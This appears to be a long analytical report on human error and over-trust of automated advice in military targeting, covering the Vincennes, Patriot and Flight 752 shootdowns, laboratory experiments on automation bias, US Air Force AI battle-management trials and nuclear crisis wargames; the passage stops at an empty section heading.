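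The radar gave a wrong direction for the airliner because people had set it up badly, and the crew had about six hours to notice. The radar did not misclassify the aircraft. Experts consulted by the Forensic Team thought the operator might have fixed on targets in his assigned sector and overlooked signs that the airliner was civilian. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because Iran did not disclose what checks he made.

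The rules required two human decisions before firing, since this operator had to press the button and his superiors had to agree. When he could not get an answer from them, he fired without their approval. A forecast based only on the approval procedure would have wrongly predicted that he would wait.

### Warnings that changed little

People had noticed most of these weaknesses beforehand. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the Vincennes fired, the USS Halyburton challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways pilot answered, turned as instructed and nearly hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the US embassy apologised. Fogarty later found that the Navy's radio warnings still did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. He also thought the pilot of Flight 655 was probably too busy to be monitoring the civilian distress frequency.

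Airline timetables first reached the ships on 28 June. The Vincennes' crew checked their copy, but could not use it to establish whether the approaching aircraft was an airliner because the flight was late. They had also heard a great deal about possible attacks. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. An approaching aircraft that ignored a challenge would naturally have seemed military.

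After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, the United States revised its rules to stress that commanders need not wait for an enemy to shoot first, which also pushed captains towards firing. The Vincennes had also missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed, because the Navy deployed it at five days' notice. The missed exercises may have mattered less than it seems, because in May the crew had practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic in the Philippines, and Fogarty judged their training adequate.

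Hawley's warnings about Patriot were more specific. He worked on studies from the late 1970s which found that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The mode's rules came largely from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where radar detects far fewer friendly objects. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews needed it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was very pleased with how it performed, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

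In 1992 Hawley described the dangers in a working paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, and spoke to the people who developed the system and its training, but by his account he "got nowhere". The Army instead shortened operators' training and put less experienced crews at the consoles. During the later investigation, a senior technical specialist told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

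This is Hawley's own account, and a person whose warning came true is likely to remember it as clearer than it was. But the Defense Science Board independently identified the same excessive trust. It also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. Hawley correctly forecast the error, but the fatal cases came 11 years later, so an official who ignored him in 1993 would have seemed right for a decade.

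After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the software's classifications and added checks before firing. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in tests of new software still made similar errors, especially when a test departed from its script.

Iran's final report called the error behind the loss of Flight 752 "unanticipated", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*. That is hard to accept if it refers to the general danger of shooting down an airliner. The military guarded against that danger by clearing each flight and requiring approval before firing, and Iran had lost 290 people to the same mistake in 1988. The specific error in aligning the radar may have surprised everyone. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had come up in exercises, because Iran released nothing about the quality of the unit's training or supervision, as the Forensic Team complained.

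### What the US Navy tried after 1988

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of highly computerised warships, and Crist proposed measuring human performance in simulated battles. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which ran for most of the decade. Researchers had naval personnel at simulated warship consoles assess ambiguous aircraft as their workload rose.

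Researchers tested new displays and new training. One experimental display showed an aircraft's recent movements and put the evidence that it was hostile beside the evidence that it was not, so an officer could see when a climb did not fit an attack. In training, crews practised passing on information before anyone asked for it, correcting each other's reports and reviewing their own mistakes after each exercise.

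The researchers scored whether teams assessed aircraft correctly and acted in time. They also scored teamwork, such as whether reports were complete and whether team members caught each other's errors. In an experiment published in 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty found that teams trained to adapt their coordination to rising stress performed better than teams without this training.

The programme thus produced evidence for shift forecasts, but not for estimating how often a crew would shoot down an airliner in war. Its remedies also best fit the Vincennes case, where correct data were available and someone only had to read them. Better teamwork would have helped the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado less, unless it had led them to question the system's classification.

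### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against the coalition's 41,000 sorties, that is one shootdown per 20,500 sorties. Neither figure is the chance that a crew will wrongly fire when the software presents a friendly aircraft as a missile. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many times crews saw such a false missile and held fire. Those cases, like the targets that reviewers reject, usually go untracked.

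Flight 752 illustrates the gap. Nine other flights left the same airport before it, and nobody fired at them. If the radar was already misaligned, they too probably appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator or his superiors may have examined each one and correctly judged it civilian, or they may never have noticed some of them. Depending on how many they judged, the record would show anything from one fatal error in ten judgements to one in one. The *Command and Control Failures* chapter of the Canadian study could not establish whether the flight information held by the military's coordination centre had reached the missile unit.

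Investigators also examine accidents in which a crew wrongly holds fire and a missile hits the ship. A collection of official reports therefore contains cases of wrongly firing and of wrongly holding fire, but almost no successes.

### The soldiers who supposedly did not fire

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 25 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired their weapons in a typical battle. He said this came from interviewing whole companies soon after they had fought. The Army once took the figure seriously, although probably nobody had counted how many men fired.

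The claim helped persuade the Army to change how it taught shooting. Recruits began to practise on human-shaped targets that popped up without warning, partly so that firing at a person would become automatic. Marshall later reported that more than half the infantrymen in Korea had fired, which seemed to confirm that soldiers were improving.

In 1988 the military historian Roger Spiller examined how Marshall had worked. The surviving notebooks contained no sign of a count, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not recall him asking who had fired. Without a count for the earlier war, nobody can say whether the proportion of soldiers who fired rose, or credit the training with a rise. Spiller's findings do not prove that most soldiers fired, and some certainly did not. Practising on realistic targets may still have been sensible.

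Interviews alone would have misled investigators about the Vincennes too. Several of its crew sincerely remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading on the ship's system taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the first official account also described the aircraft as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Investigators could correct that account because the ship had recorded its own data.

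## What do experiments with AI advice show about the people who receive it?

Accident investigators rarely learn how often a crew saw a false warning and held fire. Experimenters decide when the machine is wrong and record every answer, so they can measure how often people follow bad advice. However, their participants are usually students or paid volunteers, and they are not under attack.

### Telling bias from reasonable trust

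Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing something the machine did not flag is an error of omission. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

Because approval rates alone cannot separate these faults from sensible use, experimenters vary whether the machine is right and compare how often people follow it:

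discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Suppose software makes 50 right recommendations and 50 wrong ones, and a reviewer's score is the share of right recommendations they accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept. A careful reviewer who accepts 45 right and five wrong scores 0.8, a careless one who accepts 45 of each scores 0, and a suspicious one who accepts ten right and five wrong scores 0.1. Because carelessness and suspicion produce almost the same score, researchers need to report both shares as well as the score. Many researchers also ask people to answer before they see the advice, to find out whether it changed their minds or matched what they already thought.

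### Cadets at West Point

The most direct evidence about military users comes from 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The 702 came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, the comparison included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

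Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

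On the easier pictures, participants could see enough to check the advice. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of all trials with these pictures, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that when the AI was wrong, the public had an 18.2 per cent chance of following it and the cadets an 8.3 per cent chance, give or take three or four percentage points.

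Comparing AI advice with a human analyst's advice tests whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice. Members of the public changed theirs in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent of trials, respectively. Neither difference between AI and human advice was statistically significant, so much of what looks like automation bias here may be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

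It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, including West Point's teaching about AI, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself, identifying 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly. The public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better when the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, although five pictures are a rough measure of skill. In the same model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. The cadets also answered in 2025, three years after the public, and AI tools had become much more familiar by then.

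The study reports far more algorithm aversion than automation bias. It counts both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably much too high, because the count seems to include all the AI advice, although the paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. The 702 members of the public judged 3,510 easier pictures and had AI advice on about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580, which is close to the 1,592 trials in the team's count. If all the advice was included, a participant who chose correctly, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected the AI.

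Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, arguing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. Fogarty's investigation does not support that reading, because Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types.

The cadets' low error rate also calls for caution. The advice was right only half the time, so a cadet who ignored all of it would have shown no automation bias and done well. Ignoring software that was right 95 per cent of the time would cause avoidable errors. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Some of the staff who reviewed the school in Minab reportedly made that kind of error when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

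### Random advice about whom to kill

Civilian participants deferred to AI advice much more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The team showed 135 undergraduates pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously. In each of 12 trials, the students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

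A humanoid robot, standing in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with the student. It had introduced itself as fallible, but the students did not know its answers were random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

Students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent where the robot disagreed. Because it disagreed in half the trials, accuracy across the whole task fell by roughly nine percentage points.

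A second experiment, run online with 423 American adults, produced a larger effect. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. They reversed their identifications 67.9 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

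In both experiments, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their answer than people who had first identified enemies, so participants were easier to talk out of a strike than into one. Soldiers who fear an attack on their own side might show the opposite pattern.

Whether the participants were being unreasonable depends on how good they thought the robot was. If a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree:

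odds that the machine is right = *m*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*(1 − *m*)

If a student who was right 72 per cent of the time disagreed with a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time, the odds would be 3.5 to 1 that the machine was right. If the machine answered at random, the odds would be about 2.6 to 1 that it was wrong. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so changing their answers was consistent with that belief. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without any evidence of its accuracy.

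The students in the drone task also couldn't check the advice, because the symbol had disappeared. At West Point, the aircraft's wings and tail were still on the screen. This probably explains much of why the students gave way in most disagreements, while the young civilians in the aircraft task followed wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. An officer comparing a target with a fresh satellite image is closer to the aircraft task, while one who sees only the software's conclusion is closer to the drone task.

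Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. The experiments show that people can defer heavily to a machine whose reliability they don't know, even when they are thinking about dead children. The results can't be used to estimate how often trained operators would do so.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with some of the urgency that a task on a screen lacks. Participants first interacted with a guide robot in an ordinary task and saw how it behaved. The experimenters then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and each participant chose whether to follow the robot's directions.

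Participants followed the robot even after seeing it make mistakes in the earlier task. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the team found to stop them was to have the robot make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The team suggested that the participants may have realised there was no fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Berkun's team had the same difficulty with soldiers in the 1950s. The result is still a warning for trainers, because an operator who has seen software fail in an exercise may trust it again as soon as an alarm sounds.

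### When the clock is running

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured how time pressure affects reliance on AI. In an online experiment, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, a working but inferior one in 20 per cent, and a wrong one in 20 per cent. Some participants had a timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, while others had no timer.

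| When the AI's advice appeared | Timer | Poor advice followed | Average time | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | No | 41% | 76 s | 77% |
| Before the person answered | Yes | 59% | 41 s | 74% |
| After the person answered | No | 36% | 79 s | 79% |
| After the person answered | Yes | 44% | 55 s | 76% |
| Never | No | – | 86 s | 66% |
| Never | Yes | – | 44 s | 51% |

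When the advice was on screen from the start, the timer made people 18 percentage points more likely to follow poor advice. But most of the advice was good, so their overall accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. A commander could reasonably accept more automation bias to limit the loss of accuracy under time pressure, as long as the software stayed as accurate in war as it had been in testing.

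The deadline's effect varied between experiments. In an earlier one, the team switched the timer on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people and found no significant increase in reliance on poor advice. People who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. Target reviewers might do the same, so those in the Iran war may not have become more careful when the number of strikes fell.

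The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. In a headquarters where staff see the software's recommendation before forming their own judgement, accepting it is the quick option.

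### The US Air Force's own trials

In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, worked on simulated problems with and without AI tools. After the first trial, the colonel in charge said that machine support could dramatically speed up decisions and improve them, as quoted in Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

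In the second trial, the software matched weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that it produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person checking 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* adds that the algorithms still needed supervision because they could propose bad or nonsensical options.

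The third trial, with American, Canadian and British operators, covered whole plans of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and electronic support it would need. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable. People working without it typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans.

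These results make automation bias look less dangerous than it may be. An operator who accepted every plan from the best software would get three bad ones in 100, compared with 52 from people working alone. But the Air Force compared the best machine results with typical human ones, and staff had to add the effects of weather by hand. An average also gives little information about when the errors occur. Three bad plans would be much more dangerous if they all appeared when an enemy did something new than if they were scattered at random.

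The releases on the second and third trials do not state how often operators accepted faulty plans or whether the organisers planted any. Researchers in the second trial collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, but the Air Force published no figures from this data. A later release, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, claims that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures on reliance or error.

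The Air Force reported that the operators' trust grew. A lieutenant who began as a sceptic said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. But a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An exercise in which the AI performs well may therefore leave operators less prepared for a rare failure.

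### Does it help to know about AI?

The survey of 9,000 adults suggests that knowing a little about AI can lead people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with somewhat higher scores relied on AI too much, and the effect levelled off among people who scored highest.

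The proposed explanation is that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. This is plausible, but the survey did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different scores may also have differed in other ways. The survey also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

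If the pattern is causal, a one-hour briefing that showed officers what a new system could do might make them rely on it more than they would with no briefing. The cadets' results are more encouraging about long training, but they don't show which part of it helped. A proper test would randomly assign similar officers to different courses and then give them all the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

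### Warnings, delays and second reviewers

Displaying uncertainty can change behaviour, though not always for the better. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The label made little difference to the matched public sample, who changed their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of trials respectively. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but both sources were equally unreliable. A label saying that a system is well tested protects people only if it is true and the testing resembles the situation they are in. None of these experiments displayed a separate probability for each target, as real software might.

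General warnings seem to do little to stop people deferring to AI advice. The robot in the drone task told everyone that it could make mistakes, and most still deferred to it. Holbrook and colleagues did not run a version without the warning, so the warning may have reduced deference somewhat.

There is better evidence for making people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Under time pressure in the alien task, this cut the share of poor advice that people followed from 59 to 44 per cent. It helped most with people who tended to rely too much on the AI. Their accuracy on hard questions rose from 55 to 70 per cent, although this came from an exploratory analysis.

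The delay averaged 14 seconds per question. A headquarters clearing 1,000 targets would need almost four extra hours of reviewers' time, which it could cover with more staff, but a ship's crew with a missile in range for seven seconds could not use the method. Answering first is also not enough by itself. Participants in the drone task answered before hearing from the robot and still gave way in most disagreements. Answering first probably helps when people can return to the evidence and see who is right.

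None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. The Minab case suggests that adding one achieves little if both people read the same faulty record. It would be more promising to have the second reviewer judge the original images without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Researchers could test this with the aircraft task, but they would need to count both how often pairs of cadets approved a wrong answer and how often they rejected a right one. Without the second count, the arrangement could appear to succeed just by making people ignore the software.

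### What these results can forecast

Wrong or random advice changed people's answers in about 8 per cent of the relevant trials in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. The experiments also counted their cases differently, so an average of their figures would mean little. They cannot be used to estimate how often such advice would change people's decisions in war.

The experiments are more useful for forecasting how behaviour shifts with conditions. A forecaster should expect operators to accept more bad advice when they see the software's recommendation first and have less time to think, and less when they can check the evidence themselves. The deadline result comes from one experiment about fictional aliens, and an earlier experiment did not clearly show the same effect. The effect of being able to check is inferred from two quite different tasks. A forecaster can therefore give the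 likely direction of these shifts for soldiers, but should not promise a shift of 18 percentage points.

Forecasts of human error have the firmest support. Students, online volunteers and officer cadets all sometimes abandoned a correct answer because a machine contradicted it, so some operators will almost certainly do the same in war. The experiments also indicate that designers should first examine screens that show a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

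The alien task also offers modest help in forecasting individual behaviour. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who relied on poor advice more than most and those who relied on it less. Participants' behaviour in the first ten minutes helped predict their group in the next ten. The statistics reported for people under time pressure imply that about 67 in 100 stayed in the same group, compared with 50 by chance. Personality questionnaires predicted the group only marginally. An armed force that wants to know which operators trust software too much would therefore do better to watch them work with poor advice than to give them a questionnaire, though the prediction would be wrong for about 33 in 100 even a few minutes later.

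## What have wargames and simulated crises found about people's choices?

In the experiments with AI advice, people mostly answered one question at a time on their own, and no enemy reacted to their answers. Wargames add an enemy who reacts, and armed forces have used them for about two centuries to rehearse possible wars.

### How a wargame produces evidence

Suppose a headquarters wants to know how its officers would respond to a blockade of an allied island. Five officers play their own government, five play the enemy, and a few umpires run the game. Everyone reads a scenario describing the crisis, each side's forces and each government's aims. The teams then write their moves. One team might send a convoy with two destroyers, while the other lays mines. The umpires decide what happens when the convoy meets the mines, using dice, a computer model or their own judgement, and tell each team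 only what it would know in reality. This step is called adjudication. The teams then move again, and note-takers record the orders and the arguments behind them.

The officers chose to send the convoy, and the discussion shows why. The umpires' rules determined the loss of a destroyer. The game is therefore evidence of how such officers choose, but it can't show whether the mines would really have sunk the ship. The enemy team's moves also need careful interpretation, because they show how the headquarters' own people think the enemy would act.

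### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a game called Proud Prophet to test its strategies for a war with the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly took part. The political scientist Paul Bracken describes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) how the American side used limited nuclear strikes, expecting them to make the Soviets stop. The Soviet team treated them as an attack on the whole country and responded with a massive strike, and the United States then launched one of its own. In the game, half a billion people died in the first exchanges.

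Bracken credits the game with turning officials against several of the strategies it tested. Outsiders can't fully check this, since the Pentagon has released only part of the record. Americans also played the Soviet side, so that side's massive reply shows what American specialists expected from Moscow.

A single play can show that an outcome is possible, so planners who had assumed that limited strikes would stay limited now had to explain why real Soviet leaders would be more restrained than the people who had just played them. But one play provides almost no evidence of how likely the outcome is. Even if the chance of all-out war in such a game were only 5 per cent, about one play in 20 would end that way, so this result is compatible with any chance from about 5 to 100 per cent. Officials are also more likely to remember and retell a game that ends in catastrophe than one that ends in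 a standoff.

### Playing the same game many times

In an experimental wargame, researchers address this problem by running the same game many times, changing one condition, and randomly assigning players to each version. They then compare how often players escalate in each version to see what effect the condition had.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the bolder players all end up in one version, provided there are enough plays. Suppose 30 per cent of teams normally escalate. Researchers would need about 40 plays of each version to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent, and about 160 of each to detect a rise to 45 per cent. With five people in a team, the larger study would need 1,600 players, and few generals have time to take part.

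Researchers often use surveys, in which one person reads a scenario and answers alone. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both a wargame and a matching survey to test whether adding "tailored" nuclear weapons, meaning ones designed for limited or specialised use, to a country's arsenal changed what players did. The results suggest that such weapons may make nuclear use more likely, and that players may also use them in place of much larger ones. The effect was statistically significant in the survey. A government with tailored weapons could therefore use nuclear weapons more often but cause fewer deaths each time.

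### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which one player becomes US president just before a nuclear alarm. The name comes from the card that carries the president's identification codes.

*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a simulation in which the player, as US president, has 15 minutes to respond to what appears to be a missile attack. Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, warns the player to decide before time runs out, because waiting may mean losing the country's land-based missiles. Advisers present three options for a retaliatory strike, which would kill between five and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, published by IFSH, Kütt's institute in Hamburg.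 The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, without showing the player what happens next.

The time for the decision itself is shorter than the clock shows. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to an interview with Weiner, puts it at about seven minutes and reports that players launch even when they hear that the warning is uncertain or might be a false alarm.

Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, states that Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The work consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations.

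Of the 79 participants, a widely reported 90 per cent launched, or about 71 people. The true rate for similar people in the same simulation could plausibly lie between 81 and 95 per cent. Kütt described the result similarly at the time, saying in a Guardian article reposted in ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world* that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond".

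But Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launch. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The lower figure may include other groups, since the team also showed the simulation to congressional staff and other officials, or it may count launches differently. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) deposited transcripts of what each participant did and said, with release planned for December 2025. Those transcripts are a better basis for estimating the launch rate than either figure. Until someone reconciles the two figures, a forecaster can safely say only that most participants launched.

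The interviews after each session help to explain why. Weiner told The Guardian that people felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but felt pressure to decide anyway. According to Riles, Weiner found that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets rather than put human survival first. Klein's fire commanders also relied on a familiar response, but they had seen many fires. The policy professionals had never experienced a nuclear attack, so their familiar response presumably came from years of reading about deterrence.

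Weiner and Kütt conclude in a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. The launch rate alone is weak support for this, because a president who accepts a strategy of firing missiles before the enemy destroys them has a reason to launch, even if the strategy is a bad one. The interviews are better support, because people described choosing without information they thought they needed.

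The simulation also had a campaigning purpose. Its main funder was Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, which had shown it to officials in Munich in 2020. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* calls the experience "revealing, credible, and first-hand". Sirens and a short list of strikes help persuade officials that the present procedure is dangerous. If they are harsher than the real procedure, they may also raise the launch rate.

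### The option nobody listed

Players of the Nuclear Biscuit could refuse to launch, but the three options they were given were all strikes. Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether this affected people's choices. Some people chose between strikes with different death tolls, while others had the same choice plus an explicit option not to launch. More people decided against launching when that option was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

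Weiner takes this to mean that people who wanted a fourth option lacked the presence of mind to ask for it. Another possibility is that people are used to choosing from the answers a survey provides, and may have thought they weren't allowed to refuse them all. The result is relevant under either explanation, because a president who has barely rehearsed the procedure might wrongly make the same assumption when a general offers three plans and asks which one to carry out.

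*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, reports the same effect, with many people choosing "no launch" when it is an explicit option and most choosing some form of retaliation when it is not. Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the shift is unknown, though its direction is credible.

As a remedy, Weiner wants advisers to present the choice not to launch with the same visual and audio support as the strikes, which would take very little effort. Designers of any AI decision-support system that recommends courses of action could do the same, because they decide whether "do nothing yet" appears on the screen.

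### A smaller bomb beside a larger one

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues), published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2026, reports a much larger study of how the list of options affects people's choices. It was a survey experiment with no opponent and no countdown. The 2,957 American adults who took part read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States expects to win. They chose either to continue the war and lose a stated number of American troops, or to end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

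The researchers varied the expected American losses from 100 to 40,000 and left the number out for some respondents. Half the versions described a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half described one that would kill two million. Respondents then learned that the military had revised its plan, and chose again from a list containing the ground war and both bombs.

| Bomb offered at first | Chose a strike at first | Chose a strike from the full list | Of these, the smaller bomb | Of these, the larger bomb |
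|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

*(The last two columns are percentages of all respondents in the row.)*

Among people who had first seen only the larger bomb, adding the smaller one raised support for a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. This need not be a bias, since someone may sincerely think that ending the war is worth 100,000 Iranian lives but not two million. That person could consistently reject the larger bomb and accept the smaller one. When people saw only one bomb, the smaller was four points more popular than the larger (first column), which gives a rough idea of how many people reasoned this way.

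The remaining eight points are harder to defend as consistent judgement. By the end both groups had the same three options, but they had seen different bombs first, and 40 per cent of one group chose a strike, compared with 32 per cent of the other. After a plan to kill two million people, 100,000 deaths seemed modest, and one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". Answering twice does not explain the rise, because the other group also answered twice and its total hardly changed.

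The study found that a terrible option becomes more acceptable to people who have just been considering a worse one. Accounts of the study, including those in Scientific American and Post, Slovic and McDermott's *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, often call this a decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes an existing one more attractive. But in the group that could have shown a decoy effect, support for the smaller bomb fell from 31.6 to 28.2 per cent when the larger bomb was added to the list. Some people switched to the larger bomb, and others went back to the ground war, apparently because seeing both death tolls together made them realise what they had chosen.

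The same article by Post and his co-authors reports that 37.4 per cent of respondents changed their preference. In the study itself, that figure covers only the people who first saw the larger bomb, and many of them just switched from the larger bomb to the smaller one.

Expected American losses also had a strong effect. Support for the smaller bomb rose from 13.8 per cent when the article gave no number of troops to 50 per cent when it gave 40,000. For the larger bomb, it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Even with 100 Americans at risk, more than one in five respondents preferred a nuclear strike. A forecaster can be fairly confident that higher expected losses increase support for a nuclear strike, because the pattern appeared for both bombs and among both Republicans and Democrats.

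The level of support is less consistent between surveys. In the 2017 study on which the scenario is based, about 56 per cent approved of killing 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 troops. Support in the new survey did not reach that level even with 40,000 troops at stake, though the two surveys used different samples and questions.

To identify who would choose a strike, the researchers also asked about eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. People who endorsed five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who endorsed one or none. Party made little difference once the researchers took these attitudes into account. Among highly punitive people, 46.9 per cent of Republicans and 46.7 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller bomb. More than half of the highly punitive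 people still preferred to continue the ground war.

A stronger predictor was whether people said it had mattered to them that killing 100,000 was "somehow better" than killing two million. Saying so was associated with an average increase of 46 percentage points in support for the smaller bomb. But people answered that question after choosing, and those who had just picked the smaller bomb had good reason to say this mattered, so their answers explain the choice more than they predict it.

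### American officials who held back

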